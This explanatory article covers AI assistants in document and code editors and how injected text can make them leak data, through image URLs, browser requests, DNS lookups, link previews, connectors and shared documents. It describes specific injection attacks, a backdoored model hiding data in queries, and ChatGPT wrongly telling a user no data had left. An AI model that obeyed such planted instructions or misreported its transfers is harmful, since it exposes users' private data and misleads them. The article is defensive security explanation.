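# AI Assistants in Document and Code Editors: Outbound Requests, Permissions and Prompt Injection

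## What is an AI editing canvas, and what changes when it can send requests?

An AI editing canvas is a workspace where a person and an AI assistant edit the same document or code. The document usually sits in a panel beside a chat window. The person can type into it directly or ask for changes in the chat, and the assistant's edits appear in the same text. If the document is code, the editor often has a preview or a run button. OpenAI launched one for ChatGPT in October 2024 and called it canvas. Microsoft describes Copilot Pages, an editable page that opens beside its Copilot chat, as a persistent canvas. Assistants inside older editors work similarly. For example, ChatGPT has run in a sidebar in Microsoft Word since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

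An AI assistant that can only read and write the text open in the editor can at worst spoil that text. The security problem grows once the assistant, or code it writes, can make outbound requests, which are network messages to servers outside the editor. A sentence that someone else put in the document can then influence what leaves the editor and where it goes.

### How the assistant works

The embedded assistant is a language model together with its tools. The model takes in text and produces a continuation, and ordinary software around it does everything else. When the user asks for something, that software assembles one long input, called the context. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the document or the passage the user selected, descriptions of the available tools, and anything that earlier tools returned, such as search results or the contents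 of a file.

The software then shows any plain text from the model in the chat and applies any edits to the document. The model's output can also be a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to carry out an action such as a search, a file read or a command. The software adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This can happen many times before the user sees an answer.

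Much of how an AI editing canvas behaves depends on the model's training. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) describes how the company trained GPT-4o, its main model at the time, to open a canvas for a request like a blog post on the history of coffee beans and to stay in the chat for a question about dinner. In OpenAI's internal tests, the trained model chose correctly 83% of the time for writing and 94% for coding. OpenAI also trained it to make a targeted edit when the user had selected some text, and otherwise to favour rewriting the whole document. These are tendencies, and anything in the context can influence them. One user complained in a forum post titled *Canvas again* that ChatGPT would sometimes "jump the gun" and edit the document while they were still discussing a possible change. This happened without an attack, because the assistant had treated discussion of an edit as an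 instruction to make it.

When an assistant writes a program, the program runs with whatever access its environment allows. An outbound request can therefore come from a tool call during the assistant's turn or from code that the user runs later. A safeguard that monitors tool calls may not detect requests sent by that code.

### Why text in a document can act as an instruction

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that an assistant may read, so that the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker can do this without access to the user's chat, by writing the instructions into a web page, a comment or a shared file.

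This works because the user's request and the attacker's text arrive in the same context. With an ordinary database, a careful programmer sends a command with a blank in it and supplies the value separately, and the database never treats the value as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separate slot. Developers label the parts of the context by source, such as the user or a file, and train models to give the labels weight. But the labels are more text in the same sequence, and although models are trained to follow them, no mechanism guarantees that they will.

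Users also want assistants to act on text in documents, so nobody can simply forbid it. A draft might contain a note that reads "convert these figures to euros before sending", and a person who asks the assistant to finish the draft would be annoyed if it ignored the note. The note is part of the document's data, but it is also an instruction. Whether the assistant should follow it depends on who wrote it and whether that person had the authority to give it, which usually can't be determined from the text alone.

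OpenAI told users in its help page *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT* that text they paste from the internet, and news or search results that ChatGPT retrieves, can influence its responses, including the code it writes in a canvas.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a web developer who writes about language models, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. This gives a quick test of a product. If it has all three, someone who controls the untrusted content can try to have the private data sent out, but that theft fails if any one is missing.

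Suppose a finance manager is preparing a quarterly report in a canvas. A supplier wrote the section on delivery costs and hid an instruction for AI assistants in it, in white type on a white background. The instruction is to put any unpublished figures from the conversation into the web address of a chart image on the supplier's server. Earlier in the chat, the manager pasted in figures for the company's planned redundancies. She now asks the assistant to tidy the report and add a chart. If the assistant follows the hidden instruction, the code it writes requests an image from the supplier's server, using an address that contains the redundancy figures. The server returns a working chart, so the manager sees only the chart she asked for.

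If the manager had never pasted in the redundancies, and everything else in the conversation were already public, the hidden passage would still work and the request would still go out, but the supplier would learn nothing new. However, "private data" has to cover everything the assistant can reach, including the chat, its memory of old chats and any connected mailbox. A harmless-looking report therefore doesn't prove that the assistant has no access to private data.

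Another way to prevent the leak is to remove the untrusted content. Suppose the manager phones the supplier, notes down the delivery costs and writes the section herself. The redundancies are still in the chat and the assistant can still send requests, but its context no longer contains an instruction to send that information anywhere. This is the hardest condition to remove in practice, because reading other people's text is a large part of what these assistants are for.

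Finally, if the data and the hidden passage stay in place but external communication is cut off, the assistant may still follow the passage, and the redundancy figures may still end up in the code. But the request fails, and the manager sees a broken image where the chart should be. Cutting off access can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned on its canvas help page that some previews may never finish loading when network access is off, because they need external packages.

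The test shows whether a theft is possible but doesn't measure how likely it is. A system can meet all the conditions and still resist a given attack because the model ignores the passage or the user refuses to run the code. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, while real products differ by degree. An editor that can contact four approved servers communicates externally, but it is much less useful to a thief than one that can contact any server.

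"A way to communicate externally" can also include the document itself. If the supplier still has access to the finished report, the assistant can leak the redundancy figures without making a network request of its own, by writing them into an appendix that the supplier can read later. The document is then an exfiltration channel, which is any route by which private data can reach someone not entitled to it. OpenAI states in its release notes for Pages, a shared document type it introduced in 2026, that anyone who can view a Page can see the information added to it. A shared editor can therefore leak data if the attacker can read anything that the assistant can write.

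### Damage that needs no outbound request

Attackers can use injected instructions to corrupt a document as well as to steal data. The supplier's hidden passage could instead contain an instruction to lower the reported delivery costs or soften a sentence about late shipments. If the assistant complies and nobody notices, the board reads a false report. Switching off the network would not prevent this, because no data has to leave the company. The attack also falls outside the lethal trifecta, since it needs only untrusted content and an assistant that can edit.

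The remedy for corruption is to review the edits, and canvas had decent tools for that. Users could step back through earlier versions, and a "Show changes" button marked additions and deletions. But OpenAI trained the model to favour rewriting the whole document unless the user had selected a passage. A full rewrite can produce dozens of harmless changes, which make a single altered number easy to miss.

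People also tend to trust the document more than the chat. In *Canvas again*, a user explained that the chat held the discussion and discarded ideas, while the canvas held the accepted text. Someone who reads chat replies with suspicion may not reread a document they have already approved. In code, the harm can spread beyond the editor. A small change may do nothing there but later run on a machine with full network access and real passwords, so corrupting the code can be the first step in a theft.

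### From Artifacts to network access

In June 2024, Anthropic introduced Artifacts, a panel beside the chat where its assistant Claude could show documents and run small web applications. OpenAI followed with canvas on October 3, at first as a beta for paying ChatGPT users. Canvas was mostly an editor at that stage. OpenAI's announcement listed tools for reviewing, commenting and debugging code, but none for running it.

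Canvas became available to all ChatGPT users on December 10, 2024. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's Canvas feature is a real-time editor* covered it mainly as a writing tool. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT Canvas can make API requests now, but it’s complicated*, reported a more consequential change, a "Run" button on canvases containing Python code. The first click brought up a warning that the code could make network requests and interact with external systems. He asked ChatGPT to fetch download statistics from a website he named. ChatGPT wrote the code, and when he clicked "Run", a table of the results appeared.

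This surprised Willison because OpenAI had blocked all network access in Code Interpreter, ChatGPT's existing tool for running Python. Code Interpreter could read files the user uploaded. Canvas code could not, but it ran in the user's own browser and could contact outside servers. According to Willison, Artifacts could not make outbound HTTP requests at all.

Even when file access and network access are split, the conversation can connect these two parts of the trifecta. If the assistant has read something private, it can copy it into the code it writes for the canvas, and the code then needs no access to the original file. Willison raised a similar concern at the end of his post. He thought the most meaningful security impact of the change might be a new channel for data exfiltration. In the attack he described, malicious instructions get into someone's prompt and make ChatGPT gather whatever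 private information the conversation contains, open a canvas, and write Python that sends the information to the attacker.

He called this a "pretty gnarly attack" but said only that he imagined it might be possible. He published no demonstration, so the warning is best taken as a fairly specific prediction. His own harmless experiment had already shown most of the sequence, since text in the conversation had named a server and ChatGPT had written code to contact it. He had not shown that an attacker's text could trigger this in somebody else's conversation, or that the victim would then press "Run" despite a dialog asking them to review the code.

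Within weeks, on January 25, 2025, OpenAI updated canvas to render HTML and React, a popular library for building web interfaces, so that it could display a working web page next to the code. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Canvas gets a huge upgrade*, found the addition almost entirely undocumented and hit errors on nearly everything he tried. He also noticed that a canvas seemed able to import extra code libraries from a content delivery network, an outside server that hosts such files. Fetching a library is an outbound request, so there could now be a legitimate reason for a preview to contact the internet even when the user only looked at it.

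Under the heading of web safety on its canvas help page, OpenAI eventually warned that a preview's communication could be as simple as loading an image or as dangerous as sending a third party information the user had shared with ChatGPT. OpenAI also mentioned on that page that pasted text and search results feed into code, so it had described every part of the trifecta without using the name. It had ChatGPT ask the user before a preview contacted a third party that OpenAI did not know, and it turned off network access for canvas code by default for enterprise customers.

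### What remains of canvas

OpenAI began withdrawing canvas in 2026, with a notice in the second paragraph of a May 28 release note about the tone and pacing of a model called GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI wrote that canvas would no longer be available in GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-5.5 Thinking, and that writing blocks and code blocks inside the chat would take over its functions. Paying users could keep using canvas "for a limited time" through older models, until OpenAI retired those too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) contain the same text.

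Canvas has been disappearing one model at a time, and its exact end date is hard to determine. Users in a forum thread, *Canvas document Will be gone with 5.4*, expected to lose it on July 23. On July 24 one of them still had his old canvas open beside the chat but could not create a new one with the latest model. He then found that he could create one with GPT-5.3 and switch to the newer model afterwards. Another user got GPT-5.3 in some new chats but not in others. OpenAI had said in May that paying users would keep GPT-5.3 Instant for only three months, so the workaround has probably stopped working.

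OpenAI's release notes up to October 30, 2026 do not announce that canvas has ended altogether. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* omits canvas, though OpenAI says there that GPT-6 does not retire any older model that users can still select. Nearly everyone has probably lost the ability to start new work in canvas, but some old canvases may still open. A reply to *Canvas again*, apparently from OpenAI staff, gave no timeline for a successor.

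Writing blocks and code blocks have taken over from canvas in ChatGPT. Writing blocks are editable drafts inside the conversation, and since June 2026 longer ones can open in a full-screen editor. Some regular users consider them a poor substitute. In *Feature request*, AlfonsoFara missed being able to edit one section with the whole document in view, and asked OpenAI to restore canvas or build an equivalent. Code blocks matter more for security because they can run Python and preview HTML pages and React components. They do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT may ask for permission before a preview connects to outside resources. All the conditions behind Willison's warning are still present.

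OpenAI has built products that do more than canvas did. ChatGPT Sites, in public beta since July 9, 2026, lets users publish interactive websites and small applications. According to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, these can draw on each visitor's own connected accounts. Space, which launched on September 29, is a shared area for files and projects, and it contains Pages, the documents mentioned earlier. A Page is probably the closest thing to a canvas that OpenAI now offers, because it persists outside the chat, people can edit it by hand or through ChatGPT, and it can hold interactive content.

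A Page differs from a canvas mainly in how many people write in it. A canvas began as a workspace for one person and ChatGPT, and other people's text mostly entered it when that person pasted it or ChatGPT retrieved it. Several people can write on the same Page, each using their own ChatGPT, so one collaborator's text is ordinary input for another's assistant.

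## By what routes can data leave the editor?

Most routes out of an editor work because fetching something from a server also sends that server information. To load an image, a browser has to send the server the image's address, and the part of the address after the server's name can contain almost any text. Websites commonly record these addresses in their logs, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). In the earlier example, the supplier can read the redundancy figures in the log, whether the server returned a chart, a blank page or an error.

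An assistant with "read-only" web access, meaning it can look things up but not post anything, can still leak a document. Each lookup sends a request to whoever runs the server, and that request can contain text from the document.

### How much fits in a web address

An attacker who wants a whole document of 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words of English, has to encode the text first because addresses can't contain spaces and some punctuation directly. Base64, a common method, turns every three bytes into four characters. Plain English text takes one byte per character, so the encoded document has 50,000 × 4/3, or about 66,700, characters. If the attacker keeps each address to 2,000 characters, a cautious limit that nearly all web software accepts, sending the document takes 34 requests (66,700 / 2,000 = 33.35).

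The server's name and a sequence number use up some of each address, so 35 is more realistic. Japanese text usually takes three bytes per character, which would bring the total to about 100. Even 100 is small, since an ordinary news page can easily load that many images and scripts.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attack in which the model put encoded data in what looked like an ordinary search request. It used base64url, a variant of base64 that avoids characters with special meanings in web addresses. The researchers had trained a hidden backdoor into the model, so their results don't show how easily an ordinary assistant could be made to do the same, but the encoding works the same way for any model. Anyone can decode the data, though a user who glances at the address sees only gibberish.

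Attackers often want much less than a whole document. A single URL can hold a 20-character password, which becomes 28 characters in base64, or a short summary of a contract.

Data can leak through web addresses that contain no private text. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a trick that uses 36 fixed web pages, one for each letter and digit. The assistant leaks a secret by visiting the pages in the order of the secret's characters. The trick could work on ChatGPT because OpenAI lets it automatically load addresses that OpenAI's crawler has already found on the public web, and an attacker's 36 pages could be among them. It is impractical for a long document, which would take 50,000 visits, but a six-digit login code takes only six. Even then, requests can arrive out of order, and if a digit repeats, the browser may use its stored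 copy of the page instead of requesting it again.

### Who sends the request

The routes differ in what sends the request, which network it comes from and what credentials it carries. Credentials are the cookies, passwords or tokens that identify an account to a server. An attacker who collects data on their own server doesn't need them, because the stolen data is in the request. Credentials matter when a request has to open something private or change something in the user's name.

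| Route | Sender | Network | User's credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the browser | The user's browser | The user's home or office | None by default |
| Code in the provider's sandbox | A container on the provider's servers | The provider's | Usually none |
| Search and fetch tools | The provider's servers, or the user's machine if the assistant runs there | The sender's | Usually none |
| Images and link previews | The user's browser, or a server that builds the preview | The sender's | Sometimes cookies, if a browser sends it |
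| Connectors | The provider's servers, or a program on the user's machine | The sender's | A token that gives access to the connected account |
| Writes an outsider can read | The editor or a connector | Often inside one service | The user's own editing rights |

OpenAI gives a similar list in *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for an optional setting that limits outbound requests from ChatGPT. The setting disables or restricts live browsing, images, deep research, agent mode, file downloads and network access from canvas code. It also limits apps, OpenAI's name for connectors, though administrators decide this in managed workspaces.

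### Code in the user's browser

Canvas ran Python inside the browser tab. It used Pyodide, a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, which is a low-level code format that browsers can execute. Code Interpreter looked similar in the chat but ran Python on OpenAI's servers, in what Willison described as a tightly locked-down container.

A network request from canvas Python came from the user's own computer, so it reached the receiving server from the user's home or office connection and passed through any firewall or monitoring there. The user's employer might therefore have been able to see at least which server the code contacted.

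Unlike Code Interpreter, Canvas Python could also install extra packages while it ran, so a program with no network calls in its main code could still contact a server when it started.

The sandbox around OpenAI's canvas code can detect unexpected communications and ask for the user's consent, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The browser's own rules add very little protection here.

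### Why CORS doesn't stop a leak

Browsers normally prevent a script on one site from reading another site's responses. Without this rule, called the same-origin policy, any page a person visited could quietly read their webmail. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as https), a domain and a port. Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) lets a server make exceptions by adding a header to its response that specifies which other origins may read it.

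Willison found that canvas Python could call any server with compatible CORS headers. The header requirement limits which responses the code can read, but it doesn't stop the code from sending data in what developers call a simple request. According to *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)*, a page on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, the browser sends a simple request first and checks the response for permission afterwards. If the header is missing, the script gets an error, but the server has already received the request and everything in it.

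Simple requests include ordinary fetches and POST requests whose content is labelled as form data or plain text. A POST request carries its data in a separate body, which has no limit like the 2,000-character one on addresses. A script in the browser can therefore send the whole 50,000-character document in one request, without encoding it in base64 or splitting it into 34 pieces. Browsers allow this because servers already had to guard against such requests from web forms, which could send them to any site long before scripts could.

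For other kinds of request, the browser first sends a short message called a preflight and holds back the real request until the server allows it. This doesn't protect the victim either. The preflight goes to the same address as the real request, so any data in the address has already reached the server. The attacker also runs that server and can configure it to allow the real request, with a header that lets any origin read the response.

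CORS can be a bigger obstacle for honest users than for thieves. A thief can set the necessary headers on their own server, but someone who wants to chart data from a weather service can't change that service's headers, and the chart fails if they are missing.

The system effectively protects data on other sites from a script, but it was not designed to protect data the script already has. Protecting that data requires a rule about where the page may connect, such as a content security policy or an allowlist.

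By default, browsers send no cookies with a script's request to another origin. A script can ask the browser to include them, but third-party cookie rules still apply, and under CORS the script can't read the response unless the server explicitly accepts requests with credentials from the script's origin. An injected script therefore can't normally read the user's bank account just because the user is logged in, but it can still send out whatever the assistant has written into the code.

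### Requests to the user's own network

Code in a browser runs behind the user's router and can try to contact printers, office file servers and programs on the same computer, none of which are normally reachable from the internet. Attackers have long used ordinary web pages to exploit this access. In a common attack, a malicious page tries to change a router's settings so that the user's later web traffic goes to the wrong sites. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent the change, because the page doesn't need to read the router's reply.

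Browsers have recently begun to ask users for permission before a site connects to their local network. Chrome for Developers (2025) announced such a prompt for Chrome, and Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025) reports the same prompt in Microsoft's Edge from version 143. Firefox followed in 2026 with a gradual rollout in desktop versions 151 to 153, with Android to come later, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Firefox 154 extended the protection to WebSockets, which are connections that stay open in both directions, according to Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls*.

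Editors often run previews in a frame, a smaller page embedded in the main one. According to MDN's *Local network access*, a frame from a different origin can't request local access unless the main page passes the permission down. If the main page does, the browser records the user's decision under the main page's origin. A user who allows local access for one harmless program could then be allowing it for the next program the assistant writes in the same editor.

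None of this applies to requests sent to an attacker's server on the public internet. The prompt might stop injected code from reaching an office wiki, but the same code can send the redundancy figures to a public address without triggering it.

### Code in the provider's sandbox

When code runs in the provider's sandbox, requests come from the provider's servers, so they don't carry the user's browser cookies and normally can't reach the user's local network. But the sandbox may hold the user's files, as Code Interpreter's did. Protecting those files therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's block on network access, which turned out to have a gap.

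Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that the container could look up domain names even though it could not connect to outside servers. The domain name system, or DNS, translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address. If the local resolver has no stored answer, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server. Code in the container can then look up a name in the attacker's domain that starts with encoded data, and OpenAI's DNS infrastructure carries the data to the attacker as part of the query.

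Sending data through DNS lookups is slower than sending it in web addresses but still practical. A full domain name can hold at most 253 characters, and DNS treats capital and small letters as the same, which makes base64 unreliable. Base32 avoids that problem but turns every five bytes into eight characters, so the 50,000-character document becomes 80,000 characters. If about 200 characters of each name are free for data, the document takes 400 lookups.

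The attack required the victim to paste in a malicious prompt, perhaps one advertised as a productivity trick, or to open a custom version of ChatGPT that the attacker had built. Check Point Research built one that posed as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and asked about them, the patient's name and the model's assessment reached the researchers' server without an approval prompt appearing. The user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, and ChatGPT answered that it had not. According to Check Point Research, the model operated on the assumption that the environment couldn't send data out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer.

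OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

Check Point Research's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, published on September 8, 2026, describes another leak, which didn't need the public internet. OpenAI's containers could not contact each other, but they all installed software packages through the same internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could attach text to items in that service, and that containers belonging to other accounts could read it. The attacker left instructions there and gave the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that made the victim's ChatGPT look for them. In the demonstration, ChatGPT fetched email through the victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the same place, where the attacker's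 session collected it. OpenAI has since shut down the service, as eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* also reports.

Both fixes closed a particular channel. They also show that "no network access" usually means no direct web connections, and that a sandbox may still depend on several other services.

### Search and fetch tools

When an assistant in a web-based product such as ChatGPT uses a tool call to search the web or open a page, the provider's servers usually make the request. The user's employer can't see this request, because only the user's connection to ChatGPT passes through its firewall.

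An attack called ShadowLeak used this route against deep research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long investigations, when a user asked it to analyse their inbox. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* describes how an email with hidden instructions got the agent to encode personal details in base64 and send them out with its page-opening tool. Researchers reported the problem to OpenAI on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August. Because the data left from OpenAI's cloud, neither the user nor their organisation could see it leave.

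When an assistant runs on the user's computer, as many coding assistants do, its fetch tool may send requests from there. *Takedown* (2025) examined the fetch tools of several coding agents and found one that required no user approval. That agent's context included the contents of open files by default, so an attacker could make the agent send them out without first getting it to read anything else.

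A search tool is usually a weaker channel because the query goes to a search company, whose logs the attacker cannot access. This protection is lost if the tool also accepts a full web address as a query, as in an attack on Notion's assistant.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often instructions in a web page could make an agent leak private data. The agent automatically fetched the title, description and text of any page the user mentioned, and the user always asked for a summary of the page. The researchers put their instructions in the fetched material, including parts of the page that a reader wouldn't normally see. The agent sent private data to the researchers' server in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the answer was usually a good summary.

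The 89% figure comes from an agent that used a small model with seven billion parameters and almost no standing instructions, and the researchers had placed the private data directly in its context, so it is not a leak rate for current products. The finding about the final answers probably applies more widely, because the tool call and the summary are separate outputs and checking one can't detect a problem in the other.

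Lan and colleagues also had the agent split the data across several requests. This cut the amount exposed in any single request by 73% and got past simple filters that look for sensitive data in outgoing traffic.

### Images and previews that load without a click

Chat windows commonly turn a short piece of formatted text into an image. The model writes the image's address, and the browser requests it as soon as the answer appears. If the address contains private data, the request sends that data to the image's server before the user has had time to read the answer. CORS doesn't prevent this, because a page can display an image from another site without permission to read its contents. The request comes from the user's network and may carry cookies for the image's server, though the attacker doesn't need them.

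Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and has followed it since on his blog, Embrace The Red. Microsoft restricted image loading in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI added its first safeguards in December 2023, but Rehberger found ways around them, and the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS lacked them for a time. OpenAI strengthened the checks around August 2025. Rehberger considers this a significant improvement but worries that developers may forget to apply the checks to new features, as apparently happened with the apps.

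A live preview in an editor can trigger many more of these requests, because a web page can contain images, fonts and scripts from many servers, and the browser may request them all as soon as it displays the page.

Sometimes a server fetches the image for the browser. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, from trackr.live, points out that the application may already trust this server. The attacker doesn't learn the user's network address but still receives the data.

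Link previews can leak data in a similar way. Messaging services such as Slack and Discord fetch any address that someone posts to show a title and picture. Willison (2024), passing on a warning from Rehberger, noted that an assistant with private data could post a link whose preview leaks it. The messaging service sends this request from its own network, without the user's cookies. An editor that carefully controls its own requests could therefore still leak data if its assistant can post to a chat channel. PromptArmor, a security firm, reported that OpenClaw, an AI agent, was exposed to this by default when people used it through Telegram. Developers can switch off previews for messages their apps post to Slack, but they have to think to do so.

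### Connectors

A connector sends requests to a particular service, such as a mailbox or a file store. The requests usually include a token the user granted when linking the account, so the service treats them as coming from the user. The assistant can use the connector to find private data and, if the connector can send email or share files, to disclose that data to others.

An attacker may run the service behind an untrusted connector. A tool normally can't see the conversation, only the arguments that the assistant fills in, such as a city name for a weather lookup. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker writes the tool's name and description so that the assistant both chooses the tool and passes its context as arguments. The attacker can then keep a copy of the conversation while the tool returns a correct forecast.

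OpenAI's advice on Lockdown Mode reflects this difference. It rates reading from a trusted app as a lower risk, because a read leaves nothing for an outsider to find. For an untrusted app, it advises against both reading and writing. Querying an attacker's service is another case in which a read sends data out, because the attacker receives the query.

### Writes that an outsider can read

An assistant can leak data by writing it somewhere the attacker can already read, as with the appendix in the supplier's report. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported an example involving Google's assistant Gemini and Google Calendar, based on research by the security firm Miggo.

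The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its description. The instructions took effect when the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday, and Gemini read the calendar, including the invitation. Following the instructions, Gemini summarised the victim's private meetings for a particular day and put the summary in the description of a new event, while giving the victim a harmless reply. According to Miggo, the attacker could see the new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations".

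Every request in this attack went to Google's services and used the victim's legitimate access, so a firewall would have detected nothing unusual, and blocking unknown servers would not have helped. The attack would have failed where the calendar's sharing settings kept the new event private. Google fixed the problem after Miggo reported it.

Praetorian, another security firm quoted in the article, argued that any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to is a potential exfiltration channel. This is true only if the attacker can read the result, which is often hard to determine. For example, a comment on a document may trigger an email to everyone who follows it, including a former contractor, and the name of a new file may appear in a folder that outsiders can list.

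OpenAI advises administrators to avoid write actions, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see the effect. To confirm this in a shared editor, they need to know who can open the document now and who may gain access later. The limits on how much data a web address can carry also don't apply to edits, so an assistant can copy all 50,000 characters into a shared document in one edit, as plain text.

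## Whose permissions does a request use?

When an assistant queries an issue tracker through a connector, the tracker receives a valid token for a known user and returns whatever that user may read. Nothing in the request shows whether the query began with a comment somebody else left in a document. If it did, the assistant has used one person's access to carry out another person's instruction. This is known as the confused deputy problem, a name that comes from a 1988 paper about an accident with a compiler.

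### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Norm Hardy called a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, wrote a debugging report to whatever file the user named. It also wrote statistics to a file in a system directory called SYSX, so its operators gave it a licence to write any file in that directory.

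The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging report. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records with the report.

Hardy found a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write a user's output to SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging report was correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which it meant to use for a given file.

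Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability to pass to the compiler for that file, so they can't start the attack.

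### The assistant as a deputy

An assistant that holds its user's access is a deputy in much the same position as the compiler at Tymshare. The attacker at Tymshare ran the compiler, but an attacker in a shared document leaves some text and waits for a person with better access to run the assistant. Hardy touched on this arrangement too, noting that a program gets the authority of whoever runs it and that Trojan horses (programs that secretly work against their user) depend on this. An assistant under injection is partly a confused deputy and partly a Trojan horse, because nobody wrote it to be malicious but the text it reads can make it behave as if somebody had.

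This affects how much capabilities would help. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, recommends them for AI agents. They would stop a comment from directing the assistant to a file for which it has no capability. But if the user wants help with the issue tracker, the assistant needs a capability for the tracker, and an injected instruction can make the assistant use it. The model is choosing among permissions it legitimately holds, based on text whose source it can't reliably identify. Capabilities therefore help most if the surrounding software grants only a few, chosen for the task before the assistant reads anything untrusted.

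### What a valid token proves

Connectors commonly get access through OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords. A program that had the password could do nearly anything the user could, and the user couldn't restrict it to certain data or a certain period. To cut off one program, the user had to change the password, which cut off all the others.

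OAuth gives each program a separate credential, called an access token. Suppose Ann wants her assistant to read her company's issue tracker. The assistant's software sends her browser to an authorisation server, a login service that the tracker trusts. She logs in and approves a list of permissions, and the server issues a token to the software. The software attaches the token to every request, and the tracker checks it before answering. The software never handles Ann's password, and the token has a limited scope and lifetime.

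The service defines what its scopes mean. A file store might have one called "files:read" and another called "files:write". If Ann grants only a read scope on the tracker, the assistant can't use her token to close an issue or change its text, even if the model follows an injected instruction to do so. This restriction doesn't get in her way if she only wants to look things up.

But it doesn't keep the tracker's contents secret. An assistant that can read the tracker and write to a document that outsiders read can publish the tracker's contents there. Ann may have approved the two permissions months apart, on two companies' login pages, and neither company could have warned her about the combination.

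Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them (Jones and Hardt, 2012). The tracker can check that the token is genuine and unexpired and that its scope covers the request, but it can't check whether Ann wanted the request. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes this as a problem of timing. OAuth records the user's consent once, when they grant access, and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. In her view, the software around the agent should check that the user still wants the action.

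The gap between a user's consent and the assistant's action is widest when the assistant runs unattended. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced automations that start when something changes in a connected app, such as when new information arrives in a channel the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor. The connected account must have access to the event and to any information the task uses, which is again a check on access. Anyone who posts in the channel can trigger the assistant and write part of what it reads.

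### What the MCP specification requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own rules for tokens, and the current version took effect on July 28, 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support was rolling out across Claude products. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorisation is optional, but a server that supports it over HTTP should follow the specification. A server that runs locally and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means a key in a settings file. A connector can therefore use MCP without anyone having seen a consent screen.

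For servers that do support authorisation, most of the firm requirements concern where a token can go.

| Rule | Strength | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The client names the server it wants a token for | Must | A token that works at several services |
| The server rejects tokens meant for other services | Must | Reuse of one service's token at another |
| The server never forwards the client's token to another service | Must | Requests that slip past the other service's controls and confuse its logs |
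| Tokens never appear in the query part of a web address | Must | Tokens in ordinary address logs |
| The client asks only for the scopes it needs | Should | Broad access through a stolen token |
| The authorisation server issues short-lived tokens | Should | Long use of a stolen token |

Suppose Ann also connects a charting service that is run by a stranger and trusts the same login provider as the tracker. Without the first two rules, the stranger could use the token that Ann's assistant sends with a chart request to get into the tracker. If the token names the charting service as its recipient and the tracker checks the recipient, the tracker rejects the token.

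The rules on scopes are looser. A server should specify which scopes it needs when the client first makes contact. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback because a general-purpose client rarely has enough information to choose, so the authorisation server and the user can decide at the consent screen. But it also lists advertising every possible scope as a common mistake and warns that users reject dialogs that list too many. If a server advertises every scope and doesn't specify which ones it needs, Ann must choose between a very broad token and no connection.

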